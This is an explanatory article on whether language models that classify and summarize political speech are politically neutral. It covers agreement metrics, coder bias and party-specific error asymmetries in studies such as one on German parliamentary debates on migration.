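# Political neutrality of language models that classify and summarize political speech

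## How language models are used to read political speech

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to written instructions, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. Political scientists give these models speeches, party manifestos and social media posts and ask them to label statements by, for example, whether they concern immigration, whether they are populist, or how left-wing they are. Parliaments, newsrooms and voters use the same models to summarize what politicians said. Other people rely on these labels and summaries, so it matters whether the models are neutral between parties.

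A language model could be called neutral if it agrees with human coders, makes equally many mistakes about each party, disregards who is speaking, gives stable results, represents every side fairly in a summary, or gives voters balanced answers. It can meet one of these standards and fail another. Defining any of them precisely requires some technical terms and a clear understanding of how a model processes text.

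### Three tasks

Suppose an opposition politician says this (the statement is invented):

> "It is a disgrace that this government turns away the foreign nurses our hospitals are begging for."

A researcher may want a label from a fixed list. If the list contains topics, the nurses statement could go under immigration or health care, and if only one label is allowed, somebody has to decide which takes priority. A similar problem arises if the list contains frames, the aspects of an issue that a speaker emphasizes. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) uses a list of policy frames on which the statement fits at least two entries: "capacity and resources", which covers shortages of people, and "health and safety", which covers access to health care.

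The researcher may instead want to give the statement a numerical score. On a seven-point scale of immigration policy, it belongs toward the open end. Its place on a general left-right scale is much less clear, because a conservative worried about staff shortages could say the same thing. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, place whole manifestos on such scales in two steps. They ask a model for a summary of 300 to 400 words on what the manifesto says about one issue, and then ask for a score based on the summary. Skipping the summary gave substantially worse results. With this design, anything the summary leaves out cannot affect the score.

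Summarizing a statement is a separate task from labeling it. "The speaker criticized the government for refusing entry to foreign nurses and said that hospitals need them" is a fair summary of the statement. "The speaker called for more immigration" overstates it, and "The speaker attacked the government over hospitals" leaves out the position on immigration. There is no fixed list of correct summaries, so judging a summary takes different methods from judging a label.

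### Sentiment and stance

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, while stance is its position for or against a particular target. The nurses statement has a negative sentiment, but its stance is favorable toward admitting foreign nurses and unfavorable toward the government. A stance label therefore has no meaning without a specific target, and researchers can get this wrong. In the coding instructions of Gilardi and colleagues, the task is to label a tweet's stance toward Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, but their article also describes the task as labeling stance toward *repealing* Section 230. A tweet that demands repeal is negative under the first wording and positive under the second.

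The difference between tone and stance matters for neutrality. Opposition parties complain often, so a method that mistook tone for stance would record them as hostile to whatever they complain about, including policies they want more of. Stance is also harder to label than tone. Puschmann and Meyer (2026) compared five classification models on news articles, checking them against 36,320 human coding decisions. Simpler and cheaper models did well on the easier tasks, but large language models with suitable instructions were better at detecting stance toward climate policies and movements.

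### A labelling run, step by step

Imagine a researcher who wants to know what share of statements in a parliament are hostile to immigration.

The researcher starts with a codebook, the written rules that a human or model coder follows to label each text. A usable rule might read: label a statement "hostile" if the speaker argues for admitting fewer immigrants or presents immigrants as a threat or a burden; criticism of the government's immigration policy does not count by itself. Under this rule, the nurses statement is "not hostile". Many researchers never write such a rule. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurement tasks in leading journals and found that in 29 of them the researchers named the concept with a word or short phrase but did not define it.

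Even a detailed codebook may leave out more than its writers realize. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) discuss a codebook for identifying who claims credit and who shifts blame in statements about European Council summits. Coders with several rounds of training agreed at 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha (defined below), while independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model that receives only the codebook is in the same position as those independent coders.

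The researcher then writes the prompt, the text that goes into the model. It usually contains the codebook, the permitted labels and the statement. A "few-shot" prompt also includes some labeled examples, while a "zero-shot" prompt has none. The researcher also picks a model version and sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random the output is. These choices form the configuration. Small changes to it can alter the labels, so other researchers need a record of it.

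The model then returns text, which the researcher has to map to a label. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend structured output, which forces each reply into a set format, such as a single whole number. Without it, one reply may be "2", another "two", and a third a paragraph containing the score. Some replies contain no label because the model refuses the request. Desai and colleagues describe one study that discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another that repeated the request until the model returned a number. Both practices can distort the results. For example, if harsh remarks about immigrants trigger more refusals than mild ones, discarding the refusals removes statements that the researcher set out to count.

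The researcher checks the labels against reference labels, which human coders have usually assigned to a sample of the same texts. The texts for the final check have to be kept separate from those used to develop and choose prompts. If a researcher tries ten prompts on the same sample and keeps the best, that prompt's score will be partly due to chance. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10 to 20 percent of the human-coded texts to develop prompts, 40 to 60 percent to choose among them, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for a single final test.

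Once the model has processed the speeches, researchers use its output for statistical analysis, such as counting speeches, tracking trends or comparing parties. Random errors in that output mostly obscure relationships in the data, but systematic errors push the result in one direction, and collecting more speeches does not correct this bias.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

A confusion matrix compares a model's labels with those of human coders. For example, the coders and the model might each label the same 100 statements, with the coders labelling 20 of them as hostile to immigration.

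| | Model: hostile | Model: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: hostile** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Reference: not hostile** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Most of the common measures are fractions of these numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts on which the model's label matches the reference label | 88/100 = 0.88 |
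| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of texts with the property that the model finds | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of texts without the property that the model leaves unmarked | 72/80 = 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of the texts marked by the model that do have the property | 16/24 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity) | 0.73 |

Accuracy is easy to understand but misleading when a label is rare. A model that answered "not hostile" every time would score 0.80 on this sample while finding none of the hostile statements. That model would have a low F1, because F1 is low whenever precision or sensitivity is low. But F1 does not count the 72 statements that the model being evaluated correctly labeled "not hostile". With more than two labels, researchers compute F1 for each label separately and often report the average, known as macro F1.

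Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among coders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the model and the human coders disagree on 12 statements in 100, so observed disagreement is 0.12. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200, of which 44 are "hostile" and 156 "not hostile", differ. This is 2 × 44 × 156 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.345. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.345, or 0.65. For the model that always answers "not hostile", alpha is −0.11, slightly worse than chance, even though its accuracy is 0.80.

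On a numerical scale, alpha can also take account of how far apart two scores are, commonly by squaring the difference. Fang and colleagues give an example with ten student conversations that a model and human experts scored from 0 to 2. The scores matched in three cases, and the model's score was one point too high in the other seven. Alpha was 0.222, and it rose to 0.894 after the researchers revised the prompt. Alpha depends on the size of the disagreements and not on who scored higher, so a reader could not tell from 0.222 alone that every error went the same way. None of the measures in this section takes account of the speaker's party either, so every figure would be the same whether the 12 errors in the confusion matrix were spread evenly across a parliament or all concerned one party.

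### From hand-coded manifestos to language models

Political scientists were turning speech into data long before they had language models. The best-known effort, the Manifesto Project, has labelled more than three million sentences from about 5,000 party manifestos. Benoit and colleagues write that this work took decades and costs too much to repeat, so nobody knows how closely a second team's labels would match.

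Counting words was the cheap alternative. *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) proposed treating texts as "data in the form of words" rather than as discourse to interpret. The method scores each word by how often it occurs in texts whose positions are already known, then places a new text by averaging the scores of its words. It works at any scale and in languages the researcher cannot read, but it handles meaning badly. Benoit and colleagues contrast a line from *Das Kapital*, in which capital lives like a vampire by sucking living labor, with a British Liberal Democrat promise to consult on a living wage. Both are pro-worker, but the first is far more radical, a difference that any reader sees at once and that word-count methods struggle to detect. The nurses statement would cause similar trouble, since "disgrace", "turns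 away" and "foreign" could all appear in a speech against immigration.

In 2023 Gilardi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 6,183 tweets and news articles to label, using the instructions they had written for their research assistants. They gave the same tasks to crowd workers, people who do small jobs online for small payments. ChatGPT's accuracy was higher by about 25 percentage points on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. This result prompted much of the later work, but accuracy here meant matching the research assistants on texts where two of them agreed. On the simplest question, whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59 to 83 percent. The study also reported that two runs of ChatGPT at a low temperature gave the same label 97 percent of the time, against 79 percent for two trained humans, but this consistency doesn't show that the labels were correct, because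 a model can repeat the same mistake.

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, avoided relying on human labels by choosing a task with a known answer, which was to name a politician's party from a single tweet. On 500 tweets by US politicians, GPT-4 was right 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent for the majority vote of three experts and 85.4 percent for the most common answer among ten crowd workers. This is strong evidence that a model can pick up implicit political meaning, but weaker evidence about labels such as "hostile" or "populist", which can't be checked against a record of party membership.

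Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024), in *Large language models as a substitute for human experts in annotating political text*, compared GPT-4 with expert coders on tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. GPT-4 matched the experts up to 95 percent of the time, and less often on longer articles. For party manifestos, Benoit and colleagues found that language models' scores typically had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys. The scores could still be politically biased, because moving every party the same distance to the left would not change the correlation. Some researchers had doubts from the start. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators*, concluded that chatbots are only sometimes reliable.

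Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these early studies, but researchers' checking of model output has improved less. Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and late 2025, and found 27 that used language models to measure a concept. The researchers reported no validation for 8 of the 50 measurement tasks in those papers, and for some other tasks they used tiny human-coded samples, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue that political scientists adopted the models faster than they developed ways to evaluate them. They advise freezing the instructions and then testing competing configurations against human-coded samples before labelling the full collection.

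### Two uses, two kinds of cost

A model that labels or summarizes political speech may be used for research or to inform voters, and the same mistake causes different harm in each case.

Individual labels hardly matter in research, because the researcher wants a total or a comparison. In the earlier example of 100 statements, the model missed 4 hostile ones and wrongly marked 8 others. These mistakes partly cancel, so the estimated share of hostile statements is 24 percent, where the human coders found 20. A researcher who has human labels for a random sample can also estimate the remaining error and remove it. But an error that varies with what is being studied can ruin the results, especially if it is larger for one party than for another.

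A voter who asks an AI system where a candidate stands on immigration gets one answer about one person. The 12 mistakes do not cancel out in this use, because overlooking one candidate's hostility to immigrants does not help another candidate whom the tool wrongly labels hostile. Mislabeling the nurses statement makes one row wrong in a large research dataset, but in a voter tool it may lead a hospital worker to believe that a candidate opposes foreign nurses when the candidate had demanded more of them, and the worker may vote before anyone notices. Summaries that a parliament or a newspaper publishes carry much the same risk, because people read them one at a time and seldom compare them with the transcript.

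The voter tool has the advantage that it can quote an unclear statement and leave the judgment to the voter. If a researcher instead leaves out every unclear statement, the dataset may underrepresent the subjects that politicians have good reasons to be unclear about.

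## Agreement with human coders

It is tempting to treat close agreement between a model and human coders as evidence of neutrality. Nobody can look up the true label of the nurses statement, so the judgment of careful readers is the best standard available. If a model matches those readers as closely as they match one another, there seems to be no more reason to suspect the model of favoring a party than to suspect a human coder. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

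1. Models agree with human coders about as well as human coders agree with one another.
2. When a model and a coder disagree, the cause is usually an unclear text or an unclear rule, and not a fault in the model.
3. The human coders are not themselves slanted toward a party.
4. A model that treated parties differently would agree less well with the coders.

Recent evidence supports the claim about levels of agreement and much of the claim about unclear texts. Whether the coders are politically biased depends on who they are. The assumption that unequal treatment would result in low agreement is false.

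### How closely models match human coders

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide the most direct test in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 14 published political science studies, including one on climate change speeches at the United Nations that they added because its concept is hard to define. From each study they chose one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, and drew 100 texts at random. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, labeled the texts using the same codebooks as 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026.

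The authors did no practice coding and did not discuss hard cases, because the models would not have had access to anything learned that way. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also sets the models a lower standard to match, because, as the authors acknowledge, a trained team would probably have agreed more.

Human coders' agreement with one another varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning, 0.41 for gun control, 0.22 for the enforcement of smoking bans and −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Rare labels explain some of the low values. In four studies where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, two coders gave the same label more than 85 percent of the time, yet alpha was below 0.45. The table divides the studies at an alpha of 0.4. Its last two rows show how often the models matched the third coder on "clear" texts,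 where the other two coders agreed, and on "contested" texts, where they disagreed.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coders with one another (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with coders, leaving out Mistral 7B (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models matching the third coder, clear texts | 89% | 81% |
| Models matching the third coder, contested texts | 66% | 65% |

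Apart from Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest of the 13, the models matched the coders about as well as the coders matched one another. They did slightly better in the studies with low human agreement, though an alpha of 0.3 or 0.4 is too low for most purposes, whether people or models do the coding. Nakamura and colleagues also ran three tasks with detailed codebooks by other researchers. In one, on nostalgic rhetoric, the original coders had agreed with one another at 0.56, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.54.

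Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. The researchers recruited 165 Americans and gave each of them 20 texts from one study. They chose half of the texts because the models disagreed about them. On these harder samples, the crowd workers' average alpha with the three coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies.

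Benoit and colleagues compared models' scores for party positions with country experts' scores and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. As a benchmark, they randomly split the experts in an existing survey into two groups and correlated the groups' average scores, repeating this 1,000 times. The typical correlation was about 0.90, though somewhat lower for decentralization and the environment. On most issues, then, the models' scores matched the experts' about as well as one group of experts would match another. Each of the models' scores was an average of up to 18 scores from three models, so a researcher who asks one model once should expect lower agreement. When Benoit and colleagues repeated the analysis three months later, the new scores correlated above 0.95 with the first set.

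They also compared the distributions of the two sets of scores, because a shift of every party in the same direction would leave the correlation unchanged. The distributions were very similar on economic policy, social policy, immigration and European integration, which makes a large overall shift to the left or right unlikely. The comparison could still have missed a small shift affecting only a few parties.

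The models' scores correlated less with the experts' ratings on decentralization than on other issues. Experts placed parties all along the scale, but almost every manifesto favored decentralization, and the models' scores followed the manifestos. The experts were rating parties from everything they knew, while the models were rating documents, so the difference doesn't look like an error by either side. To match the experts more closely, a model would have had to use a party's reputation to override what the party wrote, so the scores with lower agreement were arguably more faithful to the manifestos.

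### Texts that divide everyone

The models in the 14-study comparison disagreed with coders, and with one another, mostly on texts that also divided the coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models with 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models answering "yes". The measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split.

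Even specialists had difficulty with the texts that divided the models most. For two of the studies, the researchers recruited political scientists who specialize in the subject. They agreed with one another 60 percent of the time on these texts, compared with 93 percent on the texts that divided the models least.

The researchers tested whether clearer rules would reduce disagreement. The task was to identify discussion of an adversary's domestic politics in advice to US presidents during Cold War crises. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

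The three coders had written the new rules and were labeling the same texts again, so familiarity may explain part of their improvement. Familiarity cannot explain the results for crowd workers, because the researchers randomly assigned each worker to the old or the new codebook. Workers with the new codebook disagreed with one another much less, but their agreement with the three coders did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

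This is good evidence that many apparent model errors come from the text or the codebook, but it does not show that models resolve unclear texts evenhandedly. With three coders and two possible labels, every disagreement is a two-to-one split. The 66 percent in the table is therefore how often models matched the majority on contested texts, and in the remaining cases they matched the lone dissenter. This percentage could be the same even if a model took the harsher reading mainly when one party was speaking.

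The 14 studies were not designed to detect such a pattern. Some of their texts, such as World Bank loan conditions and medieval advice to rulers, do not come from a political party, and the main results pool all the texts in a study.

### Counting ambiguous statements both ways

Some texts remain unclear even under a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that covers every defensible way of labeling them, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. For the share of hostile statements, the bounds are:

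- lower bound = clear statements labeled hostile ÷ all statements
- upper bound = (clear statements labeled hostile + ambiguous statements) ÷ all statements

Suppose two parties each make 1,000 statements. The first makes 180 that are clearly hostile to immigration and 100 that are ambiguous, so its share of hostile statements is between 18 and 28 percent. The second makes 230 that are clearly hostile and 100 that are ambiguous, so its share is between 23 and 33 percent. The second party looks more hostile, but its share could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 15 points higher than the first party's. A researcher who forced a label onto every statement would report a single number and might not notice that it depended on how the coders, or the model, had read the ambiguous statements.

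Deciding by hand which statements are ambiguous would take too long in a large collection. The proposal is to have several models label everything and to treat a statement as ambiguous if they disagree about it. Researchers then review a random sample and correct these guesses:

corrected value = guess + (reviewer's verdict − guess) ÷ probability of being in the sample

A design-based correction uses a random sample of human-coded texts to remove a model's average error from an estimate. The model's guess and the reviewers' verdict are each coded 1 for ambiguous and 0 for clear, and the correction applies only to statements in the sample. If reviewers read one statement in ten, each mistake they find counts ten times, because it represents about nine more in statements nobody checked.

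The researchers applied the method to 4,525 passages about climate change from speeches at the United Nations to find which countries present it as a security issue. They judged 24 passages in a random sample of 200 to be ambiguous. Methods that assume one correct label per passage gave precise estimates of how countries differed. When the researchers allowed either label for the ambiguous passages, it was unclear even which countries presented climate change as a security issue more often.

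The bounds reveal one source of partisan slant, but they depend on recognizing which texts are ambiguous. If every model labels a vague remark by a nationalist politician as hostile, the remark counts as clear because the models agree. A human reviewer would have to notice the other reading, and might miss it if they share the models' assumptions. The simplest version of the bounds also assumes that clear texts are labeled correctly. A more general version lets reviewers correct wrong labels in the sample.

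### Definitions and label names

A model can match human labels without applying the codebook's definition. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". One dataset of US protests includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while another widely used coding scheme excludes them. A model that relied on the everyday meaning of "protest" would label such a rally the same way under both definitions, and one label would be wrong.

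One study tested four open models, all small by current standards, on codebooks for US protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. The models had trouble following the codebooks when given only instructions, and further training on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55 percent. Newer models do much better. On 100 texts from the Pakistan data, Nakamura and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the three human coders.

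Higher accuracy still does not show whether a model is following a label's definition or its name, because both normally lead to the same answer. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by shuffling the definitions among the labels. For example, the definition of a rally might appear under "march", so a model that followed the codebook would label rallies as marches. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B.

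| Dataset | Followed the shuffled definition | Kept the original label | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Further training on human-coded examples made two small models keep the original label more often on all three datasets, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Their ordinary accuracy scores improved, but the training did not reliably make them follow the definitions more. Training a model to agree with coders can therefore make it better at reproducing past labels without improving how it applies the written definitions.

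The test is artificial. A human coder who found the definition of a rally under "march" might suspect a printing error and ignore the definition too. The models were also small, and larger ones may behave differently. But political labels often have an everyday meaning that differs from the research definition. Researchers commonly define populism as rhetoric that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, while in the news "populist" is often a name for certain parties. A model that relied on the everyday meaning would tend to overuse the label for those parties and miss the same rhetoric from others, and coders who made the same association would agree with the model.

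Tai and Li offer a way to investigate such errors. For each recurring type of disagreement, a researcher reads five to ten of the texts involved and decides whether the written rule supports the reference label, supports the model's label, is unclear, or leaves open a question that requires a new coding decision. The researcher rewrites only the unclear rules, then tests the revisions on new texts. The researcher can also replace the label names with codes such as "L001". If performance drops, the model was relying partly on the names.

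In the Pakistan data, the model found only 46 percent of the reports labeled as government attacks on civilians in the reference data. When it used that label, it was right 85 percent of the time. An analysis based on its output would therefore undercount these attacks. The F1 score for this category, about 0.60, does not show the direction of the errors.

### The politics of the coders

A model that agrees with human coders is only as neutral as they are. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's own politics affect how they label political statements. Participants, 2,000 in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States, read statements by parties and judged whether the party was in favor of something, against it, or taking no stance. Some statements were explicit, such as "immigration should be made more difficult", and others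 were vague, such as "many immigrants are crossing our borders". Some participants saw "X" in place of the party's name, because an earlier Austrian experiment had found that party labels influence coders.

The researchers measured how far each participant stood from the party on a left-right scale. Overall, this distance made no meaningful difference to whether participants labeled a statement correctly, and neither did having voted for the party or agreeing with its position. Nearly everyone labeled the explicit statements correctly.

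Results varied more for vague statements. Under a strict rule that a vague statement contains no stance, Dutch participants far from the party were correct about 10 percentage points more often than those close to it. Under a looser rule that accepted an inferred position, US participants far from the party were correct about 5 points less often than those close to it. People with more political knowledge were more likely to see a position where the sentence gave none, although this varied with the country and the definition of a stance. They may have filled in what they knew about the party.

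van der Velden and colleagues warn that a politically one-sided team could produce biased reference labels. Their main result gives this warning only limited support, since ideological distance had no general effect. The looser rule was also not part of their original plan for the study. The warning is most relevant to vague statements, which they consider the norm in political texts. They also point out that reference labels often come from a handful of people who study or work at universities, so individual differences have little chance to average out.

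Other evidence points to a stronger effect. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that coders' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels for both U.S. images and Dutch texts. The effect of coders' politics seems to depend on the task, so researchers cannot assume it is absent.

In a hypothetical example, a model learns from 100 statements about immigration, labeled by coders who all lean left. Half the statements come from a left-wing party and half from a right-wing party. Sixty are clear, and 20 of those are hostile. The other 40 are vague, 20 from each party. The coders label the right-wing party's vague statements hostile and the left-wing party's not hostile.

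These coders agree perfectly, so their alpha is 1, and a model that copies them also scores 1. A second model labels all the clear statements correctly and labels every vague statement as not hostile, whichever party made it. It disagrees with the panel on 20 statements, and its alpha is 0.53. Anyone who chose between the models by their agreement with the panel would pick the first, which is slanted.

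A politically mixed panel of coders would reveal the problem because its members would disagree about the vague statements. Adding more coders with the same views would not help. Researchers would need to record the coders' politics, which they often do not do. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* discusses three ways to use that information: adjusting labels to account for who assigned them, weighting coders to resemble the population of interest, and analyzing the differences between groups directly.

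The right panel of coders also depends on the research question. van der Velden and colleagues distinguish studies of what an author expressed from studies of how an audience understood it. Comparing political bias across newspapers requires one consistent definition of a stance and coders trained to apply it. In a study of how voters react to a speech, Republicans and Democrats may have heard different things, and a single correct label would hide the difference, so agreement with humans is meaningful only if the researcher specifies which humans.

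### How a high average can hide a gap between parties

High agreement with human coders would not show that a model is neutral, even if the coders were perfectly neutral. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 statements, and the coders correctly label 200 from each as hostile to immigration. The model finds all 200 from the first party but wrongly adds another 40, and it finds only 160 of the 200 from the second party. It agrees with the coders on 96% of the statements, yet it labels 240 of the first party's statements as hostile and 160 of the second party's.

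| | Party A | Party B | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile according to coders | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
| Hostile according to model | 240 (24%) | 160 (16%) | 400 (20%) |
| Statements mislabeled | 40 | 40 | 80 (4%) |

The model agrees with the coders on 96 percent of statements, and alpha is 0.875, higher than the three human coders achieved with one another on any of the 14 studies. The model gets the overall share of hostile statements exactly right and makes the same number of errors for each party. Yet it makes one party look 50 percent more hostile than the other when the two are equally hostile.

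*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) raises the concern that a model may label language as harmful too often or too rarely. Researchers cannot assume that such errors are random like the noise in human coding.

Good labels can also distort the size of an effect. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used labels from experts and from language models to estimate how the tone of a news article affects its perceived ideology. On partisan topics, the models' labels could show whether there was an effect and in which direction. But labels from models without task-specific training regularly produced larger effect estimates than the expert labels did. In a comparison of parties, such an error could make a modest difference look large.

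A consistent error by a model is more serious than the same error by one member of a coding team, because a single model applies it to every statement in the collection. If five coders with different views share the work, their biases may partly cancel, and comparing their labels can show if one of them is harsher on a particular party.

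## Errors that differ between parties, and how to correct for them

Partisan error asymmetry is a difference between parties in how often, or in which direction, a model mislabels their statements. Differences in direction are usually more harmful than differences in frequency, because they can make equally hostile parties appear to differ. This happens when a model mostly misses one party's hostile statements and mostly labels the other party's non-hostile statements as hostile.

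### How errors produce a false gap

The share of statements that a model labels as hostile depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the true share:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The term before the plus sign represents the hostile statements the model finds, and the term after it represents the false alarms. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 statements, of which 300 are hostile.

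| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile statements | 300 | 300 |
| Hostile statements the model finds | 240 | 290 |
| False alarms | 40 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.967 |
| Specificity | 0.943 | 0.871 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Measured share | 28% | 38% |

For party A, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.057 × 0.70 = 0.28. For party B, it gives 0.967 × 0.30 + 0.129 × 0.70 = 0.38. The results differ by ten percentage points even though 30% of each party's statements are hostile. The model makes 100 mistakes about each party, but 60 of the mistakes about party A are hostile statements it missed, while 90 of the mistakes about party B are false alarms.

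If sensitivity and specificity were the same for both parties, the model could not create a gap between equally hostile parties. It would still shrink real gaps, because the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With both at 0.9, parties with true hostile shares of 40 and 10 percent would have measured shares of 42 and 18 percent, a gap of 24 points instead of 30.

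Errors can also cancel out in a whole collection but not within each party. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Varun Kotte's audit of three small open models, found that in a sample of tweets of which 43.0 percent were hateful, the model Zephyr missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others. Its estimate of the hateful share was still exactly 43.0 percent, since 0.684 × 0.43 + 0.239 × 0.57 = 0.43. With these error rates, the mistakes cancel only when the true share is about 43 percent. If 10 percent of one party's posts were hateful and 70 percent of another's, the model's estimates would be 28 and 55 percent.

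### Errors by party in the German parliament

The most detailed evidence on real parties comes from Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*. They collected about 63,000 passages that mention migrants from debates between 1867 and 2025. Language models labeled each passage as showing solidarity with migrants (a willingness to share resources with them), anti-solidarity (restricting or excluding them), a mixture of the two, or neither. A more detailed scheme divided solidarity and anti-solidarity by the reason for each, such as shared belonging, need, or economic contribution. Trained student assistants labeled 2,184 of the passages.

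The best models came close to human performance. The researchers scored each human coder against the consensus of the others, and the humans' macro F1 was 0.48 on the detailed labels in the original test set. GPT-5 scored 0.50. On the four broad labels, the humans were ahead, 0.78 to 0.71. On a second test set, of passages from the 1860s to the 1950s, GPT-5 and the humans both scored 0.58 on the broad labels.

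The researchers then compared the models' performance by party on the human-coded passages from 1990 onward, with the speaker's name and party removed from the input. In the table, F1 is an average across the four broad labels, weighted by how common each label is. "Error" is the share of passages the model labeled as anti-solidarity minus the share humans labeled that way, in percentage points.

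| Party | Passages | GPT-5: F1 | GPT-5: error | Llama-3.3-70B: F1 | Llama-3.3-70B: error | Qwen-2.5: F1 | Qwen-2.5: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 109 | 0.92 | +1.8 | 0.83 | +14.7 | 0.70 | +24.8 |
| Greens | 142 | 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.76 | +9.2 | 0.67 | +18.3 |
| SPD (center-left) | 199 | 0.75 | +1.0 | 0.68 | −1.0 | 0.67 | +4.0 |
| FDP (liberal) | 82 | 0.72 | +2.4 | 0.74 | 0.0 | 0.62 | +15.9 |
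| CDU/CSU (center-right) | 322 | 0.67 | +2.2 | 0.63 | −12.4 | 0.66 | −1.9 |
| AfD (far right) | 121 | 0.81 | +8.3 | 0.79 | −6.6 | 0.77 | +1.7 |

Llama had both its highest F1 and its largest error in the share of anti-solidarity for the Left. Human annotators had found only two anti-solidarity passages among the party's 109, and Llama found 18. These errors barely lowered weighted F1 because most of the Left's passages expressed solidarity and Llama labeled most of those correctly. Qwen's F1 was also higher for the Left than for the CDU/CSU, although its estimate of the share was off by 25 points for the Left and nearly right for the CDU/CSU. A researcher who looked only at F1 by party could therefore have misjudged which party's estimate was less accurate.

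Llama also understated anti-solidarity in the CDU/CSU by 12 points. Together with its overestimate for the Left, this made the difference between the two parties 27 points smaller than in the human labels.

The main cause was that the models treated views a speaker was criticizing as the speaker's own. In one speech, a politician mocked the AfD's outrage over child benefits for foreigners whose children live in Poland or Romania, adding sarcastically, "What an injustice!" OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B labeled the passage anti-solidarity, and its explanation was that the speaker was denouncing the payments. Kostikova and colleagues checked 280 cases by hand in which one of three models had applied the anti-solidarity label and the human coders had not. This error accounted for 15 of Llama's 16 cases for the Left, 14 of 15 for the Greens, and none of 19 for the CDU/CSU.

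A model can thus treat parties differently even if it isn't told which party is speaking. Parties that often attack hostility to migrants will also quote and paraphrase it often, and a model that handles quotation and sarcasm badly will attribute that hostility to them. GPT-5 largely avoided this problem, with errors within 2.4 points for every party except the AfD, where it overstated anti-solidarity by 8.3 points, or ten passages. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but better overall scores alone would not show that.

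Combining models did not solve the problem either. A vote among gpt-oss-120B, Llama and Qwen on each label was about as accurate as gpt-oss-120B alone. All three models were wrong on two-thirds of the 1,112 passages that the vote got wrong.

### The pull toward neutral labels

A model may also avoid strong labels. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte tested this with 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5 percent opposed it, 16.4 percent supported it and 16.1 percent took no position. Zephyr labeled 27.9 percent of the tweets as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9 percent that way. All three gave the neutral label too often. Rewording the prompt did not remove the error. The best estimate of opposition, 53.9 percent, came from asking Mistral to reason briefly before answering.

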